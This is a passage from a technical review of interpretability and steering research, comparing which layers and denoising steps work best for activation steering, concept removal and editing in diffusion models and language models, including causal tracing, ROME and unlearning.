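| Kwon and colleagues | Faces, in pixel space | 8 × 8 | Add a trained direction | Strong |
| Wang and colleagues | Faces, in pixel space | 8 × 8 | Add a learned direction | Strong |
| Wang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, in pixel space | 4 × 4 | Add a learned direction | Weaker than at neighboring blocks |
| Schaerf and colleagues | Stable Diffusion, compressed | 8 × 8 | Insert another picture's activations | Almost none |
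| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo, compressed | 16 × 16 | Add or subtract one feature | Smallest of four blocks |

Resolution could explain why intervening at the bottleneck works for faces but not for CIFAR-10, but it cannot explain all five results. Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has the same 8 × 8 grid as that of the face models, and SDXL Turbo's mid.0 block has the same resolution as the three blocks that had more effect. Whether a model works on pixels or compressed images also cannot explain the difference between faces and CIFAR-10, since both models work on pixels.

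The text prompt may matter more than compression. Stable Diffusion and SDXL Turbo receive the prompt again in the decoder, after the bottleneck. When Schaerf and colleagues inserted the bottleneck activations of an elephant, the decoder was still receiving a prompt for a zebra and could have used it to restore the zebra. The decoder of a face model without text input has no prompt to use. This explanation is untested, but repeating the exchange with an empty prompt would be a simple way to check it.

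The edits also differ in how much of the image they change. Adding a smile alters a small part of a face that the model would have drawn anyway, while turning an arbitrary picture into a truck changes nearly everything. The methods differ too. Exchanging activations applies only the natural difference between two runs, whereas pushing along a chosen direction can apply a larger change. The natural difference may be small in the directions that matter most, as it was for the function vectors in language models that worked only at many times the natural size. So a well-chosen direction might still work at Stable Diffusion's bottleneck, even though exchanging activations failed.

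### Following a concept from block to block

Surkov and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each block, so the features of one block have no counterparts in another. Methods that follow features across denoising steps had a similar limitation. SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025), which removes concepts from images, uses one autoencoder for all steps but covers only one block. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for the same four blocks that Surkov and colleagues studied, over all 50 denoising steps of SDXL.

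To make the blocks comparable, Lei and Yao divide each block's update by its typical length and apply a small correction specific to that block. A shared encoder then represents the result with at most 20 active features. This captures about 60% of the variation in the updates, so the analysis leaves out much of what the blocks do.

For most concepts, down.2.1 had the largest share of the activation. Its share generally fell during denoising, while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. With trains, benches, horses and airplanes, some features of down.2.1 were active early and then faded as features of up.0.1 became more active. This fits the idea that down.2.1 sets up the composition and up.0.1 adds surface detail. It also makes it more likely that down.2.1 was rarely selected in RIEBench because of the benchmark's design.

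Activation shares do not measure a block's effect on the image, though. Dividing by the typical length removes differences in update size, and those differences may partly explain why some blocks have more influence than others. The training also penalized differences between the average feature activations of mid.0 and those of the other blocks, which could make mid.0 appear more involved than it is. Its growing share is therefore compatible with its weak effect in Surkov and colleagues' interventions.

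Lei and Yao also used the dictionary to remove concepts, by subtracting the ten features most closely associated with the concept in each block. This worked for most of 16 concepts. In a test on 139 prompts that had led SDXL to generate detectable nudity, only one picture still triggered the detector, although this figure does not measure changes to the rest of the picture. Styles were harder to remove. Even with 50 features subtracted per block, styles such as Van Gogh's and Monet's weakened but did not disappear. Lei and Yao attribute this to style being spread over color, light, texture and composition.

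Some removals had visible side effects. Suppressing a horse or a motorcycle could produce a person instead, often in the shape or position of the original object. Removing a green truck left the color green in the background. One feature at mid.0 was among the ten most important for cats, dogs and horses, and was active along the animal's body. Suppressing it to remove horses could therefore alter cats and dogs as well.

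## What changes in diffusion transformers, and how does the denoising step matter?

In a U-Net, the bottleneck, skip connections and resolution changes give clues about where to intervene. A diffusion transformer lacks these clues, so any differences in function between its blocks must come from depth alone.

Many recent models also no longer separate cross-attention from self-attention, through which image positions exchange information. Older editing methods relied on this separation, reusing a source picture's self-attention keys and values to preserve its structure and altering the cross-attention to change what the prompt controlled. Editing methods can no longer alter the two independently in the joint attention of an MMDiT.

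Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, tried MasaCtrl, one of the older methods, on Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a 60-block MMDiT that edits pictures from written instructions. The similarity score between the edited pictures and their sources fell from 0.557 to 0.311. MasaCtrl records the source picture's keys and values in a separate run with a neutral prompt. In joint attention the prompt also affects those keys and values, which may be why they no longer fit the run that makes the edit.

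### A combined score that rewards copying

Qwen-Image-Edit processes 4,096 tokens for the new picture alongside 4,096 tokens for the source picture. Li and Ye developed a simpler intervention that needs only one run. At chosen layers, it blends the source picture's keys into those of the new picture,

K_new′ = α · K_source + (1 − α) · K_new

and does the same with the values. They tested it on 100 instructions covering six kinds of edit. Edit match is the CLIP similarity between the new picture and the instruction. Preservation is the similarity between the new picture and the source, as measured by the image-recognition network DINOv2. The combined score is the average of the two. These are the results for α = 0.3 at all 28 denoising steps:

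| Layers | Edit match | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.388 |
| 0–15 | 0.223 | 0.754 | 0.489 |
| 15–30 | 0.219 | 0.565 | 0.392 |
| 30–45 | 0.220 | 0.585 | 0.403 |
| 45–60 | 0.204 | 0.811 | 0.507 |

Intervening in the last 15 layers gave the best combined score, and intervening in the first 15 gave the second best. But Li and Ye looked at the pictures and saw that both interventions had produced near-copies of the source, without the requested edit. When they intervened in layers 30–45, the model still made the edits, and both scores rose slightly.

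The combined score fails because it averages two scores with very different ranges. Edit match varies by only 0.02 across the table and preservation by 0.25, so differences in the average depend almost entirely on preservation. A program that returned the source picture unchanged would score 1 on preservation. Even with an edit match of only 0.20, its combined score would be 0.60, higher than any row in the table.

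Looking at the two scores separately reveals the problem at layers 45–60, where edit match fell, but not the problem at layers 0–15. Li and Ye write that only layers 30–45 improved both scores, but in their table layers 0–15 improved both by more. The case against the early layers therefore depends on inspecting the pictures. Li and Ye also treat a change of 0.0025 in edit match as noise, so this measure isn't sensitive enough to show whether an edit took place. It would be better to have people or a vision model judge whether each edit succeeded, and to compare preservation only among layers with similar success rates.

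The test also used only one blend strength for the outer layers. At layers 0–15, a 30% blend might produce copies while a 10% blend might preserve the layout and still allow the edit. At layers 30–45, where Li and Ye varied α, the effect was not monotonic. Raising α to 0.7 increased edit match to 0.228 but cut preservation to 0.438, so blending in more of the source made the result less like the source.

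### Steering a block's output or its attention

Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, compared two places to intervene in Flux.1, a multimodal diffusion transformer (MMDiT). Its first 19 blocks keep text and image tokens in separate streams that meet only in joint attention. To remove a concept such as the cartoon dog Snoopy, they ran 20 pairs of prompts with and without it and averaged the differences in activations at each text token. While the model generated new images, they subtracted the resulting direction either from the text stream as it left each block or from the text part of the attention output.

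They give an algebraic reason to prefer the block output. The state that a block receives and updates may already contain the concept, so subtracting only the difference between the updates can leave some of it behind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entry of the text stream is 2 without Snoopy and 5 with Snoopy, and that the block adds 1 without Snoopy and 2 with Snoopy. The outputs are then 3 and 7. Subtracting the difference between the updates, 1, changes 7 to 6, while subtracting the difference between the outputs, 4, gives 3, the value without Snoopy. This argument considers only one block. When 19 blocks are steered, the state entering each one after the first has already been changed, so the comparison needs an experiment.

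In Flux.1-schnell, the fast version of the model, the two methods removed Snoopy almost equally well, so we can fairly compare their damage to other subjects. The table gives the CLIP score for Snoopy and, for five other subjects, the FID (Fréchet inception distance) between pictures made with and without steering. A lower FID means the two sets of pictures are more alike.

| Measure | Block output | Attention output |
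|---|---|---|
| Snoopy, CLIP score (28.0 without steering) | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| Mickey Mouse, FID | 51.7 | 55.6 |
| SpongeBob, FID | 46.6 | 63.3 |
| Pikachu, FID | 40.1 | 74.2 |
| Dog, FID | 37.2 | 56.4 |
| Legislator, FID | 40.4 | 47.1 |

Steering the block output changed all five subjects less than steering the attention output did, and it removed more nudity. At the stronger setting of each method, steering the block output left 85 detections out of 612, while steering the attention output left 97. Their FIDs on ordinary captions were 32.3 and 34.5, compared with 31.6 for the unsteered model.

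The comparison is less clear in Flux.1-dev, the slower version. Steering the attention output reduced the Snoopy score to 12.0, compared with 16.4 for the block output, but the average FID for the other subjects was 67, compared with 33. These results do not show which site has the better trade-off, because they include no setting that removes Snoopy equally well at both.

### How much depth matters

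Konovalova and colleagues also steered separate groups of blocks in Flux.1-schnell, which needs only four denoising steps. Their method makes a second change as well, to a vector that summarizes the whole prompt. The first row below gives the effect of that change alone:

| Blocks steered | Denoising steps | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey Mouse, FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt summary only | All | 26.5 | 25.0 |
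| 0–6 | All | 21.7 | 43.4 |
| 6–12 | All | 24.9 | 33.9 |
| 12–18 | All | 26.2 | 28.2 |
| All 19 | First two | 18.8 | 51.4 |
| All 19 | Last two | 26.5 | 25.2 |
| All 19 | All | 18.7 | 51.7 |

The first group of blocks had by far the largest effect of the three. As in language models, an early change has more later blocks to act through. But the early blocks were not clearly a better place to steer once damage is considered. Steering all 19 blocks at three quarters of the strength gave a Snoopy score of 21.5 and an average FID of 38.7 for the other five subjects, nearly the same trade-off as steering the first group alone (21.7 and 36.9).

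Raw block numbers are misleading here too. After these 19 blocks, Flux.1 has another 38 that process text and image tokens with shared weights, and the experiment did not intervene on them. Blocks 12–18 are late among the first 19, but their relative depth in the whole model is only 0.21 to 0.32.

In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) covered all 24 blocks of another model, SD3.5-M. They took image models that other researchers had improved through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for qualities such as legible text in its pictures. They then froze the original models and trained constant vectors, added to the block outputs, to imitate the improved versions. Although the vectors were the same for every prompt, they recovered 90% to 96% of the reward gain in six image models. Training the vectors mattered,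 as it does in language models. For legible text in SD3.5-M, the trained vectors recovered 94% of the gain, while a mean difference recovered only 22%.

To see where the effect came from, they kept one part of the trained set and switched off the rest. These are the shares of the full set's gain that remained:

| Vectors kept | Legible text | Human preference |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 0–7 | 51% | 38% |
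| Blocks 8–15 | 59% | 53% |
| Blocks 16–23 | 15% | 22% |
| Blocks 0–15 | 99% | 81% |
| Text tokens only | 78% | 93% |
| Image tokens only | 40% | 1% |
| First half of the steps | 95% | 82% |
| Second half of the steps | 14% | 17% |

The last third of the network contributed least, but it could still be a good place to steer. The vectors were trained to work together, so one that does little in the full set might do much more if trained alone. For example, the image-token vectors kept only 1% of the preference gain when the others were switched off, but a new set trained for the image tokens alone recovered 85% of the improvement from RL. Meral and colleagues do not report the same test for groups of blocks.

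Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 sparse autoencoders at layers 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26 of two diffusion transformers. They steered only at layer 14, so their comparison of layers shows which features are available for steering, but not how the results of steering differ. At layer 2 of one model, an autoencoder reproduced 99.97% of the variation in the activations, but only 0.5% of its sampled features were active in enough pictures to be identified. At layer 26 of the same model, the figures were 94.5% and 99.5%. The share of identifiable features did not rise steadily with depth. It was 75.5% at layer 8, 52.2% at layer 14 and 97.8% at layer 20.

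At layer 14, adding a single feature to a marked region worked fairly well. With the best autoencoder for each model, it achieved 78% to 86% of the gain from a direction that Xu and colleagues had computed from the desired picture's activations. They measured changes outside the region separately, which shows when the feature has been added too strongly. In one example with a red dress, doubling the strength made the dress no redder but nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture.

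### How a change to the text reaches the picture

In an MMDiT with separate streams, choosing a site also means choosing between text and image tokens. A change to the text tokens can affect the picture only if it reaches the image tokens through joint attention. Meral and colleagues tested this by giving the image tokens the text keys and values from the unsteered model, which left only 21% of steering's gain in legible text and 11% of its gain in preference.

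Joint attention can respond to a constant push in a way that cross-attention cannot. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text tokens, and steering adds the same vector δ to every text key. With q as the image token's query, the share changes to m′, where

m′ / (1 − m′) = m / (1 − m) · e^(q·δ/√d)

If m is 20% and the exponent is 1, the share rises to 40%. The query depends on the picture and the prompt, so the same push can have different effects for different pictures and prompts. In cross-attention, an image position attends only to text, so the push multiplies all of its unnormalized attention weights by the same factor, which the softmax cancels out. In real models, normalization between the steered stream and the keys makes the push differ from token to token, so the formula is only approximate.

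### Why early steps matter most

In all three models where researchers varied the timing, intervening in the early steps produced most of the effect. Li and Ye divided the 28 denoising steps into four equal groups and intervened at layers 30–45. Intervening in the first seven steps alone produced 96% of the gain in the combined score, and each later group produced less than 5%. In Flux.1-schnell, steering the blocks in the last two steps gave almost the same scores as not steering them. The vectors for SD3.5-M had 82% to 95% of their full effect when applied only in the first half of the steps, and at most 17% when applied only in the second.

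In the first denoising steps, the network receives almost pure noise, and its predictions determine the layout of the image. Each later step starts from an image that already contains this layout and mainly adds texture and fine detail. A late intervention to change the layout would have to override the one already in the input.

The text stream may also lose influence for another reason. Konovalova and colleagues cite an analysis of Flux.1-schnell by Mazur and colleagues, which attributed 89.9% of the computation's traced influence to text-stream features at the first step and 5.4% at the fourth. The failure of Konovalova's group to steer at late steps may therefore apply only to text tokens. Steering the image tokens at the same steps would test this.

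The edits in these experiments were also suited to early steps, because removing a character, preserving the structure of a source picture and placing legible words all depend on content or layout. An edit to surface texture could well work best at later steps.

### Choosing the layer and the step together

The best layer at one step may not be the best at another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that steering changes the texture of an object in these shares of pictures:

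| Layer | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 45% |

A layer sweep at early steps would select layer 10 and miss the best combination, which is layer 20 at late steps. Sweeping the steps at layer 10 afterwards would not correct the mistake, because early steps work better at that layer. If early steering also changed the layout, a sweep that applied the vector at every step would count that damage against layer 20, even though steering only at late steps avoids it.

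In U-Nets, there is some evidence that the choice of component matters more at some denoising steps than at others. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, amplified the activations of the upward path or the skip connections during different parts of denoising. At early steps, both changes mainly altered the content of the picture. At later steps, amplifying the upward path changed brightness and tone, while amplifying the skip connections sharpened edges and detail. A test at early steps alone would have missed this difference. However, the evidence consists of example pictures, and the experiment compared types of component, not individual blocks.

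None of these five studies measures the effect of steering at every combination of layer and step in a diffusion transformer. Li and Ye varied the steps only at layers 30–45. Konovalova and colleagues varied the blocks while steering at all steps, then varied the steps while steering all blocks. Their complete grids of blocks and steps show only how well a classifier can detect a concept and how similar the steering vectors are. Lim and colleagues tested several depths in one diffusion transformer, correcting activations only in the first 40% of denoising, and got the best image quality at three quarters of the depth.

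Testing a coarse grid of layers and steps would not take much computation. Li and Ye divided the layers and the steps into four groups each, which makes 16 combinations, and tested four of them. At about 15 seconds per picture, running the other 12 on the same 100 instructions would take roughly five hours on one GPU. Repeating the grid at several strengths would multiply that time, but would also show whether the outer layers can do more than copy the source.

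One-step generators offer no choice of when to intervene, and results from them may not carry over to multi-step models. Xu and colleagues took features from the one-step model SANA-Sprint and used them in SANA, the multi-step version, adding the same direction at every step. The average gain in the marked region fell slightly, from 0.031 to 0.028, while the LPIPS distance outside it rose from 0.16 to 0.24. Some of this increase may come from the model itself, since the direction computed from the desired picture also caused more change outside the region in SANA. Adding the direction only at certain steps might reduce this change, but Xu and colleagues did not test that.

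## Does causal tracing find the best layer to edit or steer in a language model?

Causal tracing locates the activations that carry a fact through a language model. It is the best-known attempt to predict, without a sweep, where a change will work, but a direct test in 2023 found almost no relation between where tracing located a fact and how well an edit worked there. Meng and colleagues had used tracing to choose where to edit facts with ROME in 2022, and their edits worked well.

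### Three runs of one prompt

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching in which the run that receives the activation has a corrupted input. It has three steps, illustrated here with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the researcher stores every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
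2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors of the tokens in "The Space Needle" before they enter the first block. The noise is about three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, the input is again noisy, but the researcher overwrites the state of one token at one layer with the stored state from the clean run. The later blocks then compute from the mixture.

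Repeating the third step for every token and layer gives a grid of effects. To compare facts, researchers can express each effect as a share of the probability that the noise removed:

effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_clean − p_noised)

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one state raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499 / 0.922, or 54% of the probability that the noise removed. The effects of different layers need not add up to 100%, because restoring a state at layer 10 also changes what layers 11 and 12 compute.

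When researchers trace MLPs, they usually restore the outputs of several neighboring layers together. This gives larger effects but makes the location less precise, and it can change the layer where the effect peaks. Hase and colleagues explain that with a window of ten layers, the result for layer 1 comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5, while the result for layer 5 comes from restoring layers 1 to 10. Layer 5 therefore has an advantage over layers 1 to 4. When they used smaller windows on GPT-J, which has 28 layers, the peaks for individual facts moved toward the two ends of the network.

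### From average traces to an edit

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. States at the end of the prompt also had strong effects in the last layers, because by then they largely contain the answer.

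The researchers then traced the MLP and attention modules separately. At the last token of the name, the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points and attention had a peak of 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. In another experiment, they restored a state but kept the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Restoring a state in the lowest layers then had little effect, whereas restoring one in a higher layer worked about as well as before. So the early states had acted through the MLPs that followed them, and the higher-layer states already included the output of those MLPs.

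From this, Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle layers add the subject's properties to the residual stream when they process its name, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. This is why ROME edits an MLP and builds its key from the last token of the name. Its default layer in GPT-J, layer 6 (a relative depth of 0.21), also came from averaged traces.

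"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" checked the location chosen by causal tracing by applying ROME at different layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject's name. Generalization to other wordings peaked at layer 18, close to the peak of the average trace at layer 15. This supports tracing, but the evidence is a single agreement between two averages in one model.

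Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a particular fact should not help a researcher choose among those layers.

### A test on individual facts

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, traced each one with a window of five layers, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine layers. For many of the facts, the strongest tracing effect was outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit. Some peaks were at layers 1 to 3 and others at layers 16 to 20.

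Three scores from 0 to 1 measured the result of each edit. The rewrite score is the rise in the probability of the new answer divided by the largest possible rise. For example, if an edit raises that probability from 0.02 to 0.90, the score is 0.88 / 0.98, or about 0.90. The paraphrase score is the same quantity for other wordings of the prompt. The neighborhood score measures how well the edit leaves prompts about similar subjects alone. It is 1 if the probability of the new answer does not change on those prompts.

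The correlation between a fact's tracing effect at layer 6 and its rewrite score there was −0.13. It should be positive if facts are easiest to edit where tracing locates them. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to the results from all the layers together. These are the shares of the variance in each score that the regressions explained:

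| Score | Edit layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
| Paraphrase | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighborhood | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The 94.7% of variance explained by layer in the first row, the table's most famous result, probably reflects mostly ROME's failure at layer 28, the last layer tested. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every other tested layer. If it had scored 98% at eight layers and zero at the ninth, layer would explain nearly all of the variance, even though eight of the nine layers were interchangeable. The figure is therefore easy to misread as evidence that the choice of layer is critical and that tracing cannot help with it.

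Editing the last layer probably fails because no attention follows it to carry the new value to where the answer is predicted. ROME's key matches the last token of the subject's name, but the new answer has to appear at the end of the prompt.

High scores also leave little variation for tracing to predict. The paraphrase score is therefore the fairer test, since the layer explains only 27.9% of its variance. Adding tracing effects raises this by 2.4 percentage points, which is statistically significant but too small to help anyone choose a layer. The gain may not even mean that edits work better where tracing effects are larger, because the regression allowed the relationship to be positive at some layers and negative at others.

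The neighborhood score hardly depended on the layer, but another measure of damage did. Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short texts about each subject, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to those texts. Edits at later layers generally did less of this damage, while edits at earlier layers mostly did better on the other scores. When they averaged all four scores, the differences between layers shrank and the best region moved slightly toward the middle.

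Tracing also didn't save any time here. On one GPU, tracing the facts took about twelve hours, while editing all of them at eight layers with one method took about eight hours.

### Changing the task to match the trace

Causal tracing restores a true answer, whereas ROME inserts a false one. Perhaps tracing would predict the success of an edit that resembles it more closely. To find out, Hase and colleagues compared five editing problems, which they illustrate with the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They used four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads the edit over five layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The percentages are shares of the variance in rewrite score, and the gains are in percentage points:

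| Problem | Aim of the edit | ROME: layer alone | ROME: layer and tracing | Largest gain from tracing, any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 94.7% | 94.8% | 0.2 |
| Tracing reversal | Make it give the answer it gave in the corrupted run | 29.4% | 31.0% | 1.5 |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 85.7% | 85.8% | 0.3 |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 88.0% | 88.0% | 1.1 |
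| Fact forcing | Make it answer "Spain" although the name is noisy | 42.2% | 42.5% | 3.2 |

The largest gain came from fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as causal tracing. The gain was smaller for fact amplification, which has the same aim but uses a normal input. Hase and colleagues conclude that the noise creates the link. This limits the result's practical use, since nobody needs to edit a model so that it recognizes a scrambled name. The result for erasure is more surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help in deleting it.

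The conclusion held in further checks, including a second dataset, GPT-2 XL in place of GPT-J, and a different localization method that sets activations to zero. Hase and colleagues also separately tested 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, where a wrong choice of layer should have mattered most, and found that tracing added 0.2 points for ROME.

Hase and colleagues' explanation is that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to. Each block adds to the residual stream, so an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers have added about the subject. Tracing finds the layers that supply the information now, while an edit needs only a layer from which new information can still reach the answer. But they note that later layers depend on suitable input from earlier ones, and that rearranging a transformer's layers arbitrarily damages it, so where information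 enters should matter to some extent.

### A poor guide to facts, perhaps a fair guide to regions

"Tracing does not inform editing" can mean two things. The first is that tracing a fact does not predict how well an edit of that fact will work at a given layer. Hase and colleagues provide strong evidence for this, at least for short factual prompts in two older models. Their regressions do not establish the second, which is that averaging over many traces fails to identify a usable region of the network.

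Both patterns can occur in the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher traces and edits three facts at two layers:

| Fact | Tracing effect, layer 5 | Tracing effect, layer 15 | Paraphrase score, layer 5 | Paraphrase score, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 80% | 60% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 90% | 70% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 85% | 65% |
| Mean | 0.4 | 0.3 | 85% | 65% |

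The average tracing effect is largest at layer 5, which is the right layer to edit. For fact C alone, however, the effect is largest at layer 15, and editing there would lower the score by 20 points. Across the three facts, a larger tracing effect at layer 5 is not associated with a better edit at that layer.

Hase and colleagues accept that tracing has been broadly useful because it drew attention to the MLPs in early and middle layers and to the last token of the subject's name. ROME works better on average at that token than at others. It is still uncertain whether the average trace adds anything to a rough rule such as "edit an MLP well before the end". Testing this would require comparing many models to see whether those with tracing peaks in later layers are also best edited in later layers.

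Some researchers now skip the tracing step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits the moral judgments of language models, applies ROME at the default layer of a software toolkit. Skipping tracing makes sense if the right region to edit depends more on the model than on the fact being edited.

### Localization for unlearning

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model so that nobody can get it back by rephrasing the question or retraining the model a little. The rewrite score does not measure whether the knowledge can be recovered in these ways, because it uses the same prompt as the edit. An edit at the wrong site might therefore get a perfect score and still leave the old fact intact.

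Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested for such failures in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They divide localization methods into two kinds. Output tracing, which includes causal tracing, selects the components with the largest effect on the final answer. The other kind first works out the stages of recall, then selects the MLPs that look up the fact and add it to the residual stream. Later components extract the fact from the stream and turn it into an answer.

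For a dataset of athletes and their sports, the researchers used linear probes to find the lookup stage, choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy in reading the athlete's sport rose fastest. For more varied facts, they used path patching, which disturbs only the connection between two chosen components. They first identified the components that write the answer directly, then the MLPs that contribute most through those components.

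They fine-tuned only the components that each method selected, using the same number of parameters for causal tracing, the lookup method and random selection. The edits assigned false sports to 16 or 64 athletes. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, a format not used in fine-tuning. Only the lookup edits carried over to these questions to a meaningful degree, beating the other methods by more than 40%.

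Retraining showed a similar difference. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Knowing one athlete's sport is little help in guessing another's, so correct answers about the second half would suggest that the old knowledge had survived. Retraining recovered as much as 63% of that knowledge after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. In models edited with output tracing, probes of the early layers still identified the original sport with almost 100% accuracy.

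The probe result is the weakest of the three because the researchers had also used probes to choose the lookup layers. The multiple-choice and retraining results do not have this problem, and together they are good evidence that a successful edit can leave the old fact in place. Guo and colleagues explain this by showing that output tracing and unrestricted fine-tuning change a larger share of the extraction components than of the lookup components. The model then stops giving the old answer in one format, but the information stays in the stream for other components to use.

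The size of the advantage varied. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, for example, most methods did about equally well. With the more varied facts, lookup edits did best on multiple-choice questions and affected similar facts slightly less. But retraining restored almost nothing after any of the methods, so that test could not show which was better.

So localization can help with unlearning, although causal tracing did no better here than in the test by Hase and colleagues. Fine-tuning the components it selected often worked no better than fine-tuning the whole model, and sometimes worse. The lookup MLPs also beat MLPs chosen at random, so the choice of MLPs mattered. However, the study compared only a few sets of components and did not test each layer in turn, so another set might do better still. Guo and colleagues also report that Hong and colleagues tried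 to remove knowledge by changing the MLPs that held traces of it, but found no practical method that eliminated it.

### Where a signal passes and which weights create it

A component can have a large effect in activation patching even if it only passes on a signal that earlier components created. Anyone who wants to edit weights therefore needs to distinguish the components that create the signal from those that pass it on. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this. They copy the weights of one component from a model trained to follow instructions into the base version of that model, then measure whether the base model's internal state moves toward following the instruction. For comparison, they also copy the component's activation from the trained model into the base model, giving both models the same prompt.

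When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to answer in capital letters, activation patching favored attention heads in the middle layers, whereas weight patching favored MLP neurons in the early layers. The two methods' lists of top components had little overlap.

Further tests supported the idea that the two groups have different roles. Disabling a few of the heads chosen by activation patching badly damaged the behavior, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little of it. Removing the early neurons chosen by weight patching did more damage, and restoring them recovered much more of the behavior. A researcher who edited only the heads could therefore probably break the behavior but would struggle to create it.

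Activation patching was still a useful starting point. Sun and colleagues traced the 20 top heads back to the neurons that supplied them. Weight patching also identified about 35% of those neurons, on average over six instructions. For the best-matching head, the overlap averaged 54%.

The steering vectors for these six instructions worked best in yet another place, the middle to late layers. This is a reason not to assume that a behavior has a single location, but the comparison has limits. Sun and colleagues studied only instructions for which steering worked well. They also scored the early and middle components by how far the components moved the state toward the steering vector at its chosen layer, so the patching results were not independent of the steering results.

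### Patching as steering at natural strength

Patching, like steering, amounts to adding a vector, since replacing a state h with the state h′ from another run is the same as adding h′ − h. If the steering vector is the average of such differences, steering with strength α = 1 applies the average patch. The important difference is that a researcher can raise α, while the size of a patch is fixed by the two runs.

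This alone can make the two methods rank layers differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effect of a push is proportional to its length:

| Quantity | Layer 8 | Layer 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the natural difference | 2 | 20 |
| Effect per unit of length | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Effect of patching | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Effect of steering with a push of length 20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Patching has a larger effect at layer 24 because the two runs differ more there, while steering with vectors of equal length has a larger effect at layer 8. Patching the whole state at the end of the prompt is also biased toward late layers. After the last block, that state completely determines the next token, so copying it must reproduce the other run's prediction.

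The function-vector experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* shows that patching and steering can give very different results at the same layer. As described earlier, copying the natural state at one early block did almost nothing, but steering there with a function vector dozens of times longer than the natural difference worked well. The Qwen task was to put verbs into the past tense, and the Llama task was to translate English words into Spanish.

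Was the natural change too small, or did it point in the wrong direction? The researchers stretched several other directions to the length of the function vector and added them at the same block. As before, the effects are shares of the gain from copying the correct prompt's state at that block and every later one:

| Direction, at the function vector's length | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 54% | 82% |
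| The prompt's own natural difference | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural difference from other prompts | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for a different task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

In Qwen, the natural difference worked once it was long enough, so patching had failed because the difference was too short. But the vector for a different task worked just as well, which suggests that at this strength the model responded to many structured directions, not just the one for this task. In Llama, only the function vector for the right task worked, and the natural difference was not useful at that block at either length.

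The timing of the computation may explain the result in Llama. The function vector came from an attention head in layer 13, but the researchers added it at block 8, where the state at the end of the prompt may not yet contain the information that this head supplies. Patching can transfer only what the model has computed so far, whereas a steering vector can bring in information from a later layer.

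Patching would therefore have given two effective steering sites scores close to zero. The evidence is narrow, though. It covers one task and one block per model, both chosen because steering worked well there. The researchers also did not patch the other blocks one at a time, so we can't tell where patching would have had the largest effect.

### Two studies that steer where patching points

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, patched every layer and found the opposite, that the layers where patching had the most effect overlap substantially with the best layers to steer. The study covers 12 tasks, such as naming capitals and forming plurals, in six models. Nadaf steered a model in one run with a vector from a template that matched the prompt and in another with a vector from a template that didn't, then copied states between the runs. For the easier tasks, patching at certain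 layers recovered all of the lost accuracy in most models. For reversing a word or the sentiment of a sentence, it recovered none in five of the six models.

The figures for the Llama models do not fit the claim of an overlap, however. The steering layers here are averages over templates:

| Model | Layers where patching peaked | Best steering layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 12–18 | 11.0 for antonyms, 6.5 for capitals |
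| Llama-3.1-8B, Instruct | 24–32 | 13.8 for the past tense, 5.2 for capitals |

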